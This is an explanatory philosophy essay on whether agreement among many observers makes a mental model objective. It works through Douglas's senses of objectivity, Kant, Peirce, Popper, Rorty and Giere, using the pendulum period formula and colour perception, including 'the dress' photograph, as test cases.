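# Whether agreement among many observers can make a mental model objective

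## What the claim says and what "objective" can mean

A mental model is a representation that a person uses to predict something, explain it or decide what to do about it. A commuter's sense of how long the drive takes is a mental model, and so is an equation that a physicist uses to predict how a weight will swing. People often compare such models to maps. Gordon Worley's *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* describes a map as a representation of some part of the world, its territory, but goes on to argue against most of the metaphor. Some philosophers hold that a model can count as objective because many people find that it works. Others hold that an objective account describes things as they are apart from any observer, so agreement is at most a sign of objectivity.

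Philosophers use the term "intersubjective agreement" when different people reach the same judgement. The entry *Objectivity* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who step outdoors. One calls the weather chilly and the other calls it pleasant, but both read 20°C off a working thermometer.

Agreeing on a judgement differs from sharing a model. Two people share a model when they draw the same predictions from it, even if one pictures the thing and the other looks up a table. Bas van Fraassen points out in *From vicious circle to infinite regress and back again* that even a complete and correct model of the world is no use for prediction until users locate themselves in it, as walkers must find their own position on a map. So to share a model, two people must share both the representation and the rules for applying it to the case in hand. Two students using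 the same pendulum formula will predict periods about 2.5% apart if one measures a metre to the middle of the weight and the other measures only to the end of the string, five centimetres less.

### The claim and its variables

The agreement claim is the claim that a model is objective if many independent users find it reliable within stated limits. Written out with its variables, it runs:

> A model M is objective for a group of users U, over a range R and within a margin e, if many members of U independently find that M's predictions stay within e of what happens throughout R.

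The model's stated limits are R, the situations in which it is supposed to work, and e, how far off it may be. Users work independently if, given the facts, one user's report doesn't change the probability of another's. For example, a thousand students who copy the same table of results provide only one test of the model.

The rule for a pendulum's period shows why the limits are needed. The period T is the time of one full swing, and the rule is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration of gravity. The rule does not include the amplitude, which is the largest angle the pendulum reaches from the vertical. The full equation of motion, d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0, contains the sine of the angle θ. Replacing sin θ with θ, measured in radians, makes the equation easy to solve and removes the amplitude from the answer. But sin θ is smaller than θ, so gravity pulls the weight back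 less strongly than the simplified equation implies, and a real swing takes longer. Lima and Arun note in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* that the rule underestimates the period at every amplitude.

*Classical Simple Pendulum* (Denker, 2025) gives an exact formula: divide the rule's period by the arithmetic-geometric mean of 1 and cos(θ/2), where θ is now the amplitude. One finds this mean by replacing the two numbers with their ordinary average and the square root of their product, and repeating until the two agree. For 60 degrees, the starting numbers are 1 and 0.8660. One round gives 0.9330 and 0.9306, and a second gives 0.9318 for both. 1/0.9318 is 1.073, so the true period is about 7% longer than the rule's. It is 0.4% longer at 15 degrees and 18% longer at 90 degrees. A pendulum clock set by the rule would lose about 15 seconds an hour at 15 degrees and about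 four minutes an hour at 60.

How small a swing must be for the rule to hold depends on the margin of error allowed. Cook (2026), in *How nonlinearity affects a pendulum*, remarks that the question has no simple answer, although an instructor may make one up on the spot, such as "less than 10 degrees". For modest swings of amplitude θ, in radians, the true period is roughly 1 + θ²/16 times the rule's, so a margin of e allows amplitudes up to about 4√e radians. That comes to 7 degrees for an error of 0.1%, which Lima and Arun give as the typical error of timing with a stopwatch, and 16 degrees for 0.5%. For 1% it is just under 23 degrees, and Nave, in *Large Amplitude Pendulum*, puts the safe limit at 22. Denker mentions that a very good pendulum clock keeps time to a tenth of a part per million, and at that margin the rule holds only below 0.07 degrees. A user can therefore choose either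 the range or the margin, but the behaviour of pendulums then determines the other.

Textbooks give different limits for the same reason. One physics textbook from the University of Central Florida (UCF) allows angles under 15 degrees, because θ and sin θ then differ by less than 1%. Another UCF textbook, *Oscillatory Motion and Waves*, sets the limit at about half a degree for a measurement good to five digits. These limits are compatible because they assume different margins of error. But the 15-degree figure is slightly wrong, because the difference passes 1% at 14 degrees and is 1.1% at 15. A class of students can therefore agree on a stated limit and be mistaken.

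Lima and Arun compared their own timings of wide pendulum swings with two earlier sets that other physicists took with stopwatches. All three sets show the period growing with the size of the swing. Above 35 degrees the readings are too long, which Lima and Arun attribute to air resistance. They reduced it in their own experiment by hanging a small lead cylinder on a metre and a half of sewing thread, and their results lie closer to the exact curve. So people who work separately agree about where the rule fails as well as where it works, and the rule's range should specify little air resistance as well as small swings.

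Nearly any model passes if the limits in the claim are narrow enough. For example, "Every pendulum takes two seconds" is right to within 1% for small swings if the pendulum is between 97 and 101 centimetres long. The agreement claim therefore has content only if users fix the limits before they test the model. Even then, the claim is stronger when the range is wide and the margin of error is small, so objectivity on this account is a matter of degree.

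### Agreement as definition and agreement as evidence

On the constitutive reading of the agreement claim, objectivity consists in agreement alone. On the evidential reading, agreement is a reason to think the model is objective, but objectivity is something else, such as fitting the world.

Agreement can count as evidence because there are many ways to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if two people were both mistaken about something, they would probably be mistaken in different ways. Suppose two people independently choose from eleven values, and each has a half chance of picking the right one and an equal chance of picking any of the ten wrong ones. Both are right in a quarter of cases, and both pick the same wrong value in one case in forty. When they agree, the odds are therefore ten to one that they are right. If one merely copies the other, they always agree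 and the odds fall to even, so the argument depends heavily on the observers being independent.

According to the same entry, it is difficult to show that agreement goes with truth, because one would have to compare what people agree on with how things are, and people can get at how things are only through more judgements. Each person learns even that others agree through his or her own impressions. This difficulty makes the constitutive reading appealing. Immanuel Kant held that people know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. If he is right, "objective" seems to be useful only for describing judgements on which everyone agrees, or would agree under ideal conditions. Worley's *Physics is Ultimately Subjective* comes close to this view, tracing any sense of objectivity to intersubjective agreement. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that the idea of a reality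 apart from perception makes sense even to someone who doubts that anyone can know it.

The two readings differ on whether everyone could agree and still be wrong. People whose clocks are accurate to within 10%, and who never swing a pendulum wider than 60 degrees, would all find that the period does not depend on the width of the swing. Their agreement is good evidence for the true claim that the period stays the same to within 10% for such swings, but poor evidence for the false claim that it stays exactly the same. On the constitutive reading, the false claim was objectively true until someone built a better clock, unless the agreement that counts is the one people would reach with ideal instruments. Most defenders of this reading would presumably accept that condition, but then nobody can establish objectivity by counting the people who agree today.

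The schema has "if" and not "only if", so it makes agreement enough for objectivity but leaves open whether agreement is needed. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, gives a reason to deny that agreement is enough. Dasgupta counts a judgement as objective when its truth does not depend on a point of view, and a point of view can belong to a whole species. If being red consists in looking red to typical humans, all humans could agree about what is red and their judgements would still be subjective.

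On whether objectivity requires agreement, a contributor to the online discussion of *Yes, it's subjective, but why all the crabs* recalls that people once disputed whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid. Heat existed however anyone modelled it. A full definition of objectivity as agreement has to answer both objections. Neither applies if agreement is only evidence of objectivity, since evidence can mislead or be missing.

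### Senses of "objective"

Part of the dispute arises because "objective" has more than one meaning. In one sense, a thing is objective if it exists independently of minds, and a statement is objective if it is true independently of minds. Dasgupta's sense is a little different, because something can depend on an observer's position without depending on a mind. For example, whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on which side of the table one sits. "Objective" can also mean the same for all observers, which philosophers call invariance. Two diners on opposite sides of the table disagree about right and left but will measure the same distance between the salt and the pepper.

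A result is objective in another sense when it is free of personal bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, 324 metres. The figure depends on a unit and on conventions about instruments, but not on who does the measuring. People also call a result objective when a fixed procedure produces it, such as the score on a multiple-choice test that anyone with the answer key can mark.

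A judgement can be objective in one way and not in another. Dasgupta's example is the off-side rule in football. Whether a striker is off-side depends only on where the players are, so referees with a clear view should all agree. But people invented the category for a game, whereas electrons, one might think, have negative charge whether or not anybody has a word for it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004). She groups them by what one examines to decide whether a result is objective, and treats each as a matter of degree.

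| Where one looks | Sense | What one looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | People can use the result as a tool, as microscopists use electrons to make images of other things |
| | Convergent | Different methods lead to the same result, as when a birdwatcher goes by both colour and song |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence |
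| | Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all |
| | Value-neutral | The reasoner takes a balanced position among competing values |
| Social processes | Procedural | The outcome is the same whoever carries out the procedure |
| | Concordant | Competent observers, simply polled, give the same judgement |
| | Interactive | People reach agreement after arguing and criticising one another |

The agreement claim is close to concordant objectivity. Douglas finds the idea in W. V. O. Quine, who wrote that "the requirement of intersubjectivity is what makes science objective". The match is not exact, because the claim also partly involves manipulable objectivity, since the users of a model agree that it works and know this from using it. The claim also requires independent users, much as convergent objectivity requires independent methods.

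Douglas sees limits to concordance. A whole group can share an illusion, or share values that lead all its members to overlook the same thing. Someone must also decide who counts as a competent observer, and a strict standard tends to produce a group of like-minded people, whose agreement counts for less. In the schema, the choice of U can therefore decide the result in advance.

Douglas argues by cases that the other seven senses are not versions of this one. One person can check a result by several methods, so convergence is not the same as agreement between people. Someone who repeatedly drinks from a glass and refills it has good reason to believe the glass is real without a second witness. A fixed procedure removes individual judgement but keeps whatever values its designers built into it. A perfectly detached researcher may still write down the wrong number or trust a bad instrument.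 Douglas accepts that the senses often support each other, but wants to discard the value-free one, arguing that scientists need values to decide, for example, which errors would be worse.

Not everyone accepts the list as final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Inkeri Koskinen's proposal that the senses have something in common, since each names a way of averting errors caused by human failings, such as illusions, idiosyncrasies and collective biases. On that account, agreement among many users protects well against one person's quirks but poorly against a bias they all share. Ian Hacking would rather drop the word "objectivity" and ask whether people have controlled particular sources of error. If Douglas is right, the constitutive reading is true of only one kind of objectivity, the *concordant* kind, which consists in agreement by definition.

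Douglas's table omits one sense of objectivity, independence from all human knowers. Douglas believes that the world exists independently of people, but leaves this sense out because nobody can check whether a piece of knowledge is also independent of them. Critics of the agreement claim often have this sense in mind. They want a conception of the world that depends on no particular observer's standpoint, which Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere and Bernard Williams called the absolute conception. Anyone who equates objectivity with such a view can accept agreement as evidence of objectivity, but not as its definition.

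Perspectivism is the view that all scientific knowledge comes from a human standpoint, set by people's senses, instruments and theories. In *Perspectivism*, Massimi describes a family of positions between realism and its rivals. In *Scientific perspectivism* (2012), Massimi holds that beliefs are made true by facts about nature that don't depend on any perspective, but that the justification for those beliefs always does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, Paul Teller accepts scientific claims as approximately true within well-defined contexts. This is very nearly the status of the pendulum rule once the rule includes its limits.

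## Physics and art: objectivity as wide agreement

Gordon Worley defends a strong form of the agreement claim in *Physics is Ultimately Subjective*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. By "physics" Worley means models of how reality works at the most fundamental level. These models seem objective in a way that judgements about art do not. Some people admire paint splatters, blank canvases and signed toilets while others dismiss them, but nobody's taste seems to affect whether general relativity is a good theory. Worley attributes this difference to people agreeing strongly about physics and only weakly about art.

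Worley reaches this conclusion by comparing how people judge art and physics. A painting is only a collection of atoms until somebody sees it as art, and a theory exists only in the heads of those who think about it. In both cases a person encounters some part of the world and applies a test. The test for art is whether the person likes it, and the test for physics is whether the theory matches what the person observes. Observation leaves people much less room to differ than liking does, so their separate judgments about physics mostly agree. People then disregard the few disagreements and call physics "objective".

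In the discussion below the essay, Worley gives two definitions of objectivity. The stronger one is existence independent of any mind or observer. The weaker one covers "stuff that seems to be the same for all known observers", which Worley equates with intersubjective consensus. Worley suspects people of asserting the strong version and retreating to the weak one when challenged.

Worley keeps only the weak definition, arguing that nothing satisfies the strong one. Worley applies the word "existence" only to people's descriptions of the world, and there are no descriptions without someone to give them. A commenter replies that nothing satisfies the strong definition only because of how Worley defines "existence". Worley has a separate word, "being", for what the world has apart from descriptions, and some things might well have being independently of minds.

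Worley adds that nobody can be certain that anything is objective in the strong sense, because all evidence comes through experience. Worley would therefore drop the word and speak of "things that no observer has yet found sufficiently strong evidence to disagree with". But lack of certainty is a weak reason to give up a concept. A doctor who isn't certain that a bone is broken still uses "broken" to describe the state of the bone, rather than what doctors agree to call broken.

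### Objections from readers

One commenter on *Physics is Ultimately Subjective* imagines an art form in which all humans agree on which of two pictures is more beautiful, though no one knows what about the pictures they are responding to. If intelligent aliens were about to visit, the commenter would bet much more readily that they would agree with humans about what a set of magnets and iron balls will do than that they would share the human ranking of the pictures. So physics seems more objective than this art, even though humans agree about the art completely.

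Worley replies that judgements of such an art would still rest on what people like, while physics rests on what best describes their observations, so high agreement would make the art resemble physics in only one respect. That is true, but it is also the commenter's point. If art and physics can match in agreement and still differ in a way that leads people to call only physics objective, then "objective" does not mean "widely agreed on". The weak definition also oddly implies that the beauty of the pictures would be objective for all known observers until the aliens landed, and would then stop being objective even though the pictures had not changed.

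Worley also replies that the commenter has assumed an external world. Worley uses "reality" for experience itself and treats a world beyond experience as something people infer. The commenter calls this solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind, and argues that physics and art would still differ if it were true. If everyone lived in a simulation, people who explored it thoroughly would find black swans but never unicorns. Someone playing a computer game can correctly say that the monster is behind the building, although both are patterns on a flat screen. Worley then says that the two of them are quibbling over details, and that the hard line is a response to the many people who are naive realists, meaning roughly that they think the world is just as they perceive it.

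The same commenter gives opposite examples, where a question has an answer but people disagree about it, such as how well masks, vaccines or ivermectin work against COVID-19, or how much the world will warm over the next fifty years given a certain pattern of industrial activity. If a vaccine cuts infections from 20 per thousand people to 10, it will do so just as well in a town where half the residents deny it. The imagined art suggests that agreement is not enough for objectivity, and these cases suggest that it is not necessary either.

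Worley does not respond to the politicised cases, but the phrase "sufficiently strong evidence" suggests a response. People who reject a vaccine out of party loyalty have not found strong evidence against it, so perhaps their dissent does not count. This would work, but somebody would have to judge which evidence is strong enough. If people settle that by counting how many agree, the original disagreement returns; otherwise, objectivity depends on a standard of evidence as well as on agreement.

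Another commenter on *Physics is Ultimately Subjective* writes the two tests as mathematical functions. The quality of a work of art depends on the work and the viewer, while the accuracy of a theory depends only on the theory and the world. Human brains compute both functions imperfectly, but that makes only the act of judging subjective. Averaging can even remove the viewer from the first function. If three people give a painting 9, 5 and 1 out of ten, the average is 5 no matter which of them one asks. The same reasoning applies to the imagined art. "All humans prefer the picture on the left" is a fact about humans that the aliens could confirm with a survey without sharing the preference.

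Worley asks how anyone could know that there is such a distinction without relying on evidence that has passed through an observer. Nobody could, and the commenter has already granted that observers do all the assessing. But it does not follow that accuracy depends partly on who is looking, just as needing glasses to read a letter does not make its contents depend on the glasses.

Another remark in the discussion is a stronger objection to the functions. People can measure how well a theory predicts but not how close it comes to reality, and nobody knows how much closer an extra correct digit brings it. In *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, a contributor called TAG similarly argues that people can test whether a map predicts well but cannot compare it with the territory, and that several theories may pass the same tests. The commenter's formula therefore covers both predictive accuracy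 and closeness to reality. People can work out predictive accuracy, and it does not vary with the viewer once they have fixed the range and the margin of error. For example, the pendulum rule is 7% out at 60 degrees for everyone. It is much harder to establish whether a theory also describes what lies behind the observations, and Worley's doubts are more convincing there.

TAG was reviewing *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026), the book in which Worley develops these ideas. Worley argues there that people manage uncertainty by adopting assumptions that serve their goals, so the truth they can know depends on what they care about. TAG objects that this is hard to show if one separates truth from usefulness and defines truth as a match with the world. TAG adds that uncertainty varies widely: predictions are fairly secure, theories of what the world ultimately consists of are less so, and ethics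 is at least as uncertain as those theories. If so, calling both physics and art "subjective" hides a difference in how well people can check their judgements in each.

### Kant on necessary agreement

Philosophers linked objectivity to agreement long before Worley, but not all of them meant agreement among living people. Immanuel Kant states the link most directly in *Prolegomena to any Future Metaphysic that can Present itself as a Science* (1783; Jonathan Bennett's version, 2004). He separates judgements of perception, which report how sensations go together in one person's mind, from judgements of experience, which are about an object. When Kant says that the room is warm or that sugar is sweet, he does not expect others to find it so, or even to always find it so himself. "Air is elastic" can be a judgement of experience, and someone who means it that way requires everybody to connect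 the same perceptions under the same circumstances.

Kant concludes that "objective validity and necessary universal validity stand or fall together". He argues that if my judgement is about an object, anyone else's judgement about that object should agree with mine. Conversely, if my judgement agrees with everyone else's, the agreement must have an explanation, which must be that all the judgements refer to the same object.

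The second step would be weak if Kant meant the agreement found by asking people, because that agreement can have other explanations. The commenter who imagined the universal art gives Worley the same reason for treating agreement only as evidence.

But Kant requires agreement to be necessary. He says that "When the sun shines on the stone, it grows warm" contains no necessity, however often he and others have perceived it. "The sun warms the stone" does, because it adds the concept of a cause, which ties the warmth to the sunshine for anyone who judges the matter. Adding observers could never supply this necessity, since people learn from experience how things are, not how they must be. Kant believes that the necessity comes from a small set of concepts, including cause, that the mind brings to its perceptions. He therefore extends the agreement to "every possible conscious mind".

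Scholars disagree about how much someone must investigate before making a judgement of this kind. Béatrice Longuenesse and Henry Allison hold that the judgement comes at the end of an investigation, for instance after checking many more stones. Sethi (2020), in *‘For Me, In My Present State’*, replies that investigation may be necessary to justify the judgement but not to make it. Someone who says, even hastily, that the sun warms the stone is already claiming that others ought to agree. On this reading, a judgement can be of the objective kind and still be wrong.

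Sethi's reading deals well with the politicised questions. Two people who disagree about a vaccine contradict each other because each claims that everyone should judge as they do. If one person finds a room warm and another finds it cold, they don't contradict each other, because neither makes that claim. So disagreement is no sign that a question lacks an objective answer.

Kant can also explain why the universal art is not like physics. He says in a footnote that his examples of the warm room and the sweet sugar could never become judgements of experience, because they refer only to feeling, and feeling cannot become objective. If all humans liked the same pictures, their agreement would still be a coincidence of feelings. In the later *Critique of Judgment* (1790), however, he holds that people who call something beautiful demand that everyone agree, although their judgement rests on a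 feeling and ascribes no property to the object. So for Kant a demand for universal agreement does not make a judgement objective unless it rests on a concept of the object.

The claim about every possible mind is the weak point. Kant derives his list of concepts from the basic kinds of judgement in logic and says that no other set is possible. If some creature could organise its perceptions without the concept of cause, the necessity would hold only for minds like ours, and the commenter's bet on the aliens would be uncertain. Kant's equivalence also does not support Worley's strong definition, because it covers only things as they appear.

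### Peirce and the final opinion

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replaced necessary agreement with agreement at the end of inquiry. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he describes people who measure the speed of light in different ways. One uses the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results differ at first but converge as each person improves their method. Peirce expects the same of all research. He defines truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as whatever that opinion represents.

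Peirce sees that this seems to conflict with the definition he has just given of the real as whatever has its characteristics independently of what anybody thinks they are. He answers that reality must be independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, but not necessarily of thought in general. Human perversity might even cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but it would still not be the opinion that enough investigation would produce. If another species of investigators arose after humans died out, they would come to the true opinion.

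The agreement here is ideal, and neither kind of counterexample has much force against it. A political quarrel over vaccines only postpones the final opinion. In the case of universal art, investigators with different senses would have no reason to rank pictures as humans do, although they could discover that humans had ranked them that way. Peirce makes the same distinction about dreams. A dream depends on a mind, but what somebody dreamt does not depend on what anyone believes they dreamt. Human tastes are real in that sense too, but not under Worley's strong definition, which requires independence from minds.

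Peirce's account has more difficulty with facts that have left no trace. He raises the problem himself, citing lost books and forgotten details of history, and replies that we can never say a question would stay unsolved after a million years of inquiry. He points out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. Chemists could find out because starlight was still arriving for them to analyse, whereas the number of leaves on a certain oak on a certain day in 1500 has probably left no evidence. Either there is no truth about that number, which is hard to believe, or the final opinion has to include what people would have found by counting at the time.

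Inquirers might also fail to converge even when there is plenty of evidence. TAG discusses the argument that people who start from very different assumptions will agree once they have enough evidence, provided that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. That holds for ideal reasoners, but real ones may run out of evidence first, and the best hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. Peirce calls the expectation of convergence a "cheerful hope", which seems a fair description.

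Peirce defines truth by agreement, but agreement plays a smaller role in his account than in Worley's. He says that "a force outside of themselves" carries investigators to the same conclusion. If so, what they would agree on depends on the world, and someone who holds the evidential reading could accept nearly everything in Peirce's account except his definition of truth.

### Popper and tests that anyone can repeat

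Karl Popper thought that scientists have to share a method. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), reproduced on the page *Popper on scientific objectivity*, he says that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of scientists, not from individual scientists trying to be objective. One scientist puts forward a theory, perhaps convinced that nobody could fault it, and the others take this as a challenge to find fault. They settle the argument by public experience, which for Popper means experience that anybody who takes the trouble can repeat.

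So objectivity depends on whether observers could agree on the outcome of tests. A theory can be objective in this sense only if others can test it, whether everyone believes it or only its inventor does. The effect of a vaccine easily meets this standard, because anyone with the training and the means can run another trial. The trial is still repeatable if some people refuse to believe the result.

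The universal art is a difficult case for Popper. He contrasts public experience with "private" aesthetic or religious experience, but in the imagined case everyone who takes the trouble to look at the two pictures has the same experience, which makes it public by the letter of his criterion. Popper could answer that the method requires free criticism as well as repetition. The people in the example do not know what they are responding to, so they have no theory of beauty to criticise. If they formed one, such as that humans prefer pictures with a certain symmetry, they could test it, and it would be a theory about humans.

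Popper's method does need some actual agreement. To test a theory, people must accept reports of what happened in the experiment, and Popper requires that others be able to test those reports too. Since this could go on forever, testers stop in practice at reports that nobody sees a reason to dispute. This is close to Worley's "things that no observer has yet found sufficiently strong evidence to disagree with", but Popper applies it to the reports used in testing, not to define what is real. Popper's "everyone" also includes only people who have learned to understand and test scientific theories, so the choice of the group U in the agreement claim still matters, and here it depends on who gets that training.

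### Rorty and solidarity

Richard Rorty went further than Worley and saw no need for the concept of objectivity. As Axtell (2016) describes his view in *The Cartesian Anxiety and the View from Nowhere*, people can either try to justify their beliefs by relating them to a reality outside the community, which is objectivity, or justify them to one another, which is solidarity. Rorty chooses solidarity for natural science as much as for history, philosophy and politics. Solidarity rests on the agreement a community actually reaches, though Rorty hopes its members will keep trying to bring more people in.

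The objections to Worley therefore apply to Rorty in full, and Rorty would probably accept the first of them. He could say that if everyone judged an art form alike, it would have all the objectivity that physics has, since physics is only a subject on which people easily agree. Politicised questions are more awkward for him, because when two camps each agree among themselves that the other is wrong about a vaccine, solidarity gives no reason to prefer either. Rorty can point out that both camps belong to a society that runs clinical trials and usually goes by the results. But although the community decides to hold the trial and to respect it, it does not decide that 20 people per thousand fall ill in one group and 10 in the other.

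Axtell reports a similar complaint from philosophers with realist leanings, who say that judgements are answerable to the world, a phrase he takes from John McDowell, and not only to one's partners in conversation. Richard Bernstein, whose views Axtell mostly follows, accepts the complaint but thinks Rorty offers a false choice. He traces it to what he calls the Cartesian Anxiety, the fear that without a fixed foundation for knowledge there is only chaos. People who demand certainty and fail to find it tend to jump to the opposite extreme. Bernstein had Rorty in mind, but Worley's step from "we cannot be certain" to "only agreement is left" is similar. Bernstein would start from the ways people already evaluate claims, without assuming that whatever they now agree on is correct. He calls objectivity "an ongoing conflictual achievement", which is close to Popper's idea of friendly-hostile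 scientists.

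## Colour: agreement among people with the same kind of eyes

Rorty's solidarity is agreement within a community that people can join, leave or argue with. People who agree about colours also form a community, but they belong to it because they have the same kind of eyes. Nearly all of them agree without persuasion that a ripe tomato is red and its leaves are green. Yet many philosophers, including Thomas Nagel in describing the view from nowhere, leave colour out of an objective account of the world. Colour is therefore a good test of the claim that agreement can make a mental model objective, because so much of the agreement about colour comes from the observers.

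### Why different lights can match

Human eyes contain three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. Each type absorbs a broad range of wavelengths, and the ranges overlap. Visible light runs from about 400 nanometres (nm), which looks violet, to about 700 nm, which looks red. Short-wavelength cones respond most strongly near 420 nm, medium-wavelength cones near 530 nm and long-wavelength cones near 560 nm. A cone's signal depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a weak light near its peak can have the same effect as a strong light far from it. The visual system must therefore compare signals from different cone types to detect colour. Brown (2009), in *Models and perspectives on stage*, explains that later cells combine these signals so that red opposes green, which is why nobody sees a greenish red.

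The cones reduce the whole spectrum of a light to three numbers, one for each type. The response of a cone type is

> R = ∫ P(λ) S(λ) dλ,

where P(λ) is the power of the light at wavelength λ and S(λ) is the cone type's sensitivity there. Many different spectra give the same three responses, and lights that do so look exactly alike. Colour scientists call them metamers.

A pure yellow light of 589 nm can match a mixture of green light at 545 nm and red light at 670 nm. Short-wavelength cones hardly respond to any of these, so the match depends on the other two types. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yellow light produces a response of 10 in the long-wavelength cones and 6 in the medium-wavelength ones. If the green light produces 4 and 5, and the red light 6 and 1, the mixture also produces 10 and 6. Nobody with these cones can tell the two apart, although the mixture contains no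 light of 589 nm.

Someone without working long-wavelength cones has only the medium-wavelength response to compare. That person will accept the same match, but will also accept the green light alone if it is 20% brighter, or the red light alone at six times the strength, since each then produces a response of 6. Likewise, if two pieces of wool differ only in their effect on the missing cones, this person will put them in the same pile, while most other people will separate them. Roughly one man in fifty has only two working cone types.

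Allen (2009), in *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, describes the same differences across the animal kingdom. Humans can match any light they see with a mixture of three suitable lights. Cats, squirrels and rabbits have two types of receptor and need only two lights, while pigeons, goldfish and ducks need at least four. Bees have three types, as humans do, but see from about 300 to 650 nm. Two flowers that match for every human may look different to a bee if only one reflects ultraviolet. So whether two things match in colour depends on the kind of eye as well as on the things.

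### Giere on colour

The philosopher Ronald Giere used colour vision as his model for scientific knowledge in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). He wanted a position between objectivism, the view that science aims at a literally true account of the world, and constructivism, the view that scientific claims are largely human constructions. As Brandon explains in *Is perspectivism realistic enough for science?*, Giere denies that colours belong to objects alone, because things that look the same colour may have nothing physically interesting in common. He also denies that colours are only in the mind. Biologists say that monkeys with three cone types did better than monkeys with two because they could pick out ripe oranges, which suggests that the oranges differed before any monkey looked. Giere concludes that a colour is "a property of an interaction between the material world and human observers".

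Suppose one person with two working cone types and another with three look at the same carpet. For Giere, the carpet has colours only as each kind of eye sees them, so neither person sees its true colours. The person with three types gets more information, but Brown points out that on this account their view is no more correct. The two views also do not conflict, though Brandon is less sure of this, since one person may say that two patches are the same colour and the other that they are different. Giere could reply that both are right once they add the words "to eyes like mine". Scientific models that contradict each other, which trouble Massimi and other perspectivists, are harder to reconcile.

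Colour is still not a matter of opinion, because most people have three cone types, which severely limits what they can sincerely say about the colours of things. Giere therefore holds that "understanding objectivity as reliable intersubjective agreement, color judgments turn out to be quite objective". This is the constitutive reading of the agreement claim, with the group U determined by biology, so it faces Dasgupta's objection that a whole species can share a point of view. Giere accepts this, but he thinks people never get beyond a human point of view.

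If agreement is treated as evidence, its value depends on the question. If a thousand people say that two paints match in daylight, the next person with the same kind of eyes will almost certainly agree. But their agreement is poor evidence that the paints reflect light in the same way. The observers all have the same kinds of cones and miss the same differences, so the last 999 reports add very little to the first. Comparing the paints under a different lamp would be a better test.

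Worley gives a popular version of Giere's position. People agree about which things are red, expect strangers to agree about new things, and can build machines that detect red without anyone looking. But if they define red as light between 620 and 750 nm, they choose those wavelengths because many people call that light red. Worley concludes that the redness of an apple is intersubjective, rather than objective or subjective, and says the same of all the truth that people can know.

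The example shows only that human eyes explain why people have a word for this band of wavelengths. Eyes don't affect how much light an apple reflects within it. Similarly, people invented the off-side rule in football, but whether a player is off-side depends on positions on the pitch. The wavelength definition is also too simple for colours as people see them, since a mixture of red and green light can look yellow.

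### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because people disagreed about its colours. Some saw blue and black, and others saw white and gold. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words, to check whether the original choice between two answers had created the disagreement. The disagreement remained, with 57% describing it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, 11% as blue and brown, and 2% as something else.

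Differences in cones are unlikely to explain a split this large. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues attribute it to the lighting that viewers assume. Hatfield explains in *Objectivity and Subjectivity Revisited* that the light reaching the eye depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so the visual system must work out two unknowns from one value. Suppose a patch of the photograph sends the eye 20% more blue light than yellow. If the light falling on the dress also has 20% more blue than yellow, the cloth reflects both equally and is white. If that light instead has 20% less blue than yellow, the cloth must reflect 1.5 times as much blue as yellow (1.2/0.8), so it is blue.

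The photograph has few clues to the lighting. According to this explanation, viewers who take the light to be bluish, like light from the sky, discount the blue and see white and gold. Those who take it to be yellowish, like light from an old-fashioned bulb, see blue and black, and those who assume something neutral see blue and brown. The researchers could change which colours people saw by adding clear signs of the lighting. Some people who took the survey twice gave a different answer the second time.

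The dress was blue and black. About 420 people in the survey saw white and gold, many of them no doubt independently, and they were wrong about the cloth. Their judgement would count as objective if U consisted of people who assume bluish light, but by the same method almost any common mistake would be objective for those who make it. It is better to restrict the range R to scenes in which viewers can tell what the lighting is. The 57% who saw blue and black were right because the cloth looks that way under ordinary light, regardless of how many people agreed with them.

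Allen notes that people with normal vision agree about broad classes of colour but disagree about exactly which green is pure, with no trace of blue or yellow. "The leaf is green" is therefore a much safer judgement than "the leaf is a pure green", which leaves less margin for error.

### From eyes to instruments and theories

Giere extends his account to scientific instruments because, like eyes, they respond to only some of what is there and contribute something to the result. A telescope on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory satellite detected only gamma rays within a certain range of energies. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the structure of a brain, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Brown gives the example of two pictures of the Milky Way, one in visible light and one in infrared. A computer has to assign visible colours to the infrared picture because people can't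 see infrared.

In *Giere’s Scientific Perspectivism as Carte Blanche Realism*, Gensollen and Jiménez-Rolland (2021) report Giere's view that combining such pictures still leaves scientists within some perspective. He accepts that detecting an object in several ways is good evidence that something is there, but says that this "is not to be detected in no perspective whatsoever". He also expects scientists to investigate when instruments give conflicting results, on the assumption that one of them is faulty. Disagreement about the dress should be investigated in the same way, because some of the viewers misjudge the lighting.

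Giere finally extends the argument from instruments to theories. In his view, Newton's laws do not describe anything in particular until someone adds conditions. Applied to a weight on a string, for instance, they yield a model of a pendulum. Scientists then compare this model with another model, made by averaging and cleaning up their instrument readings, and never with the bare world. Giere's formula, as Brown gives it, is that a person uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose. The purpose determines how large a margin of error is acceptable.

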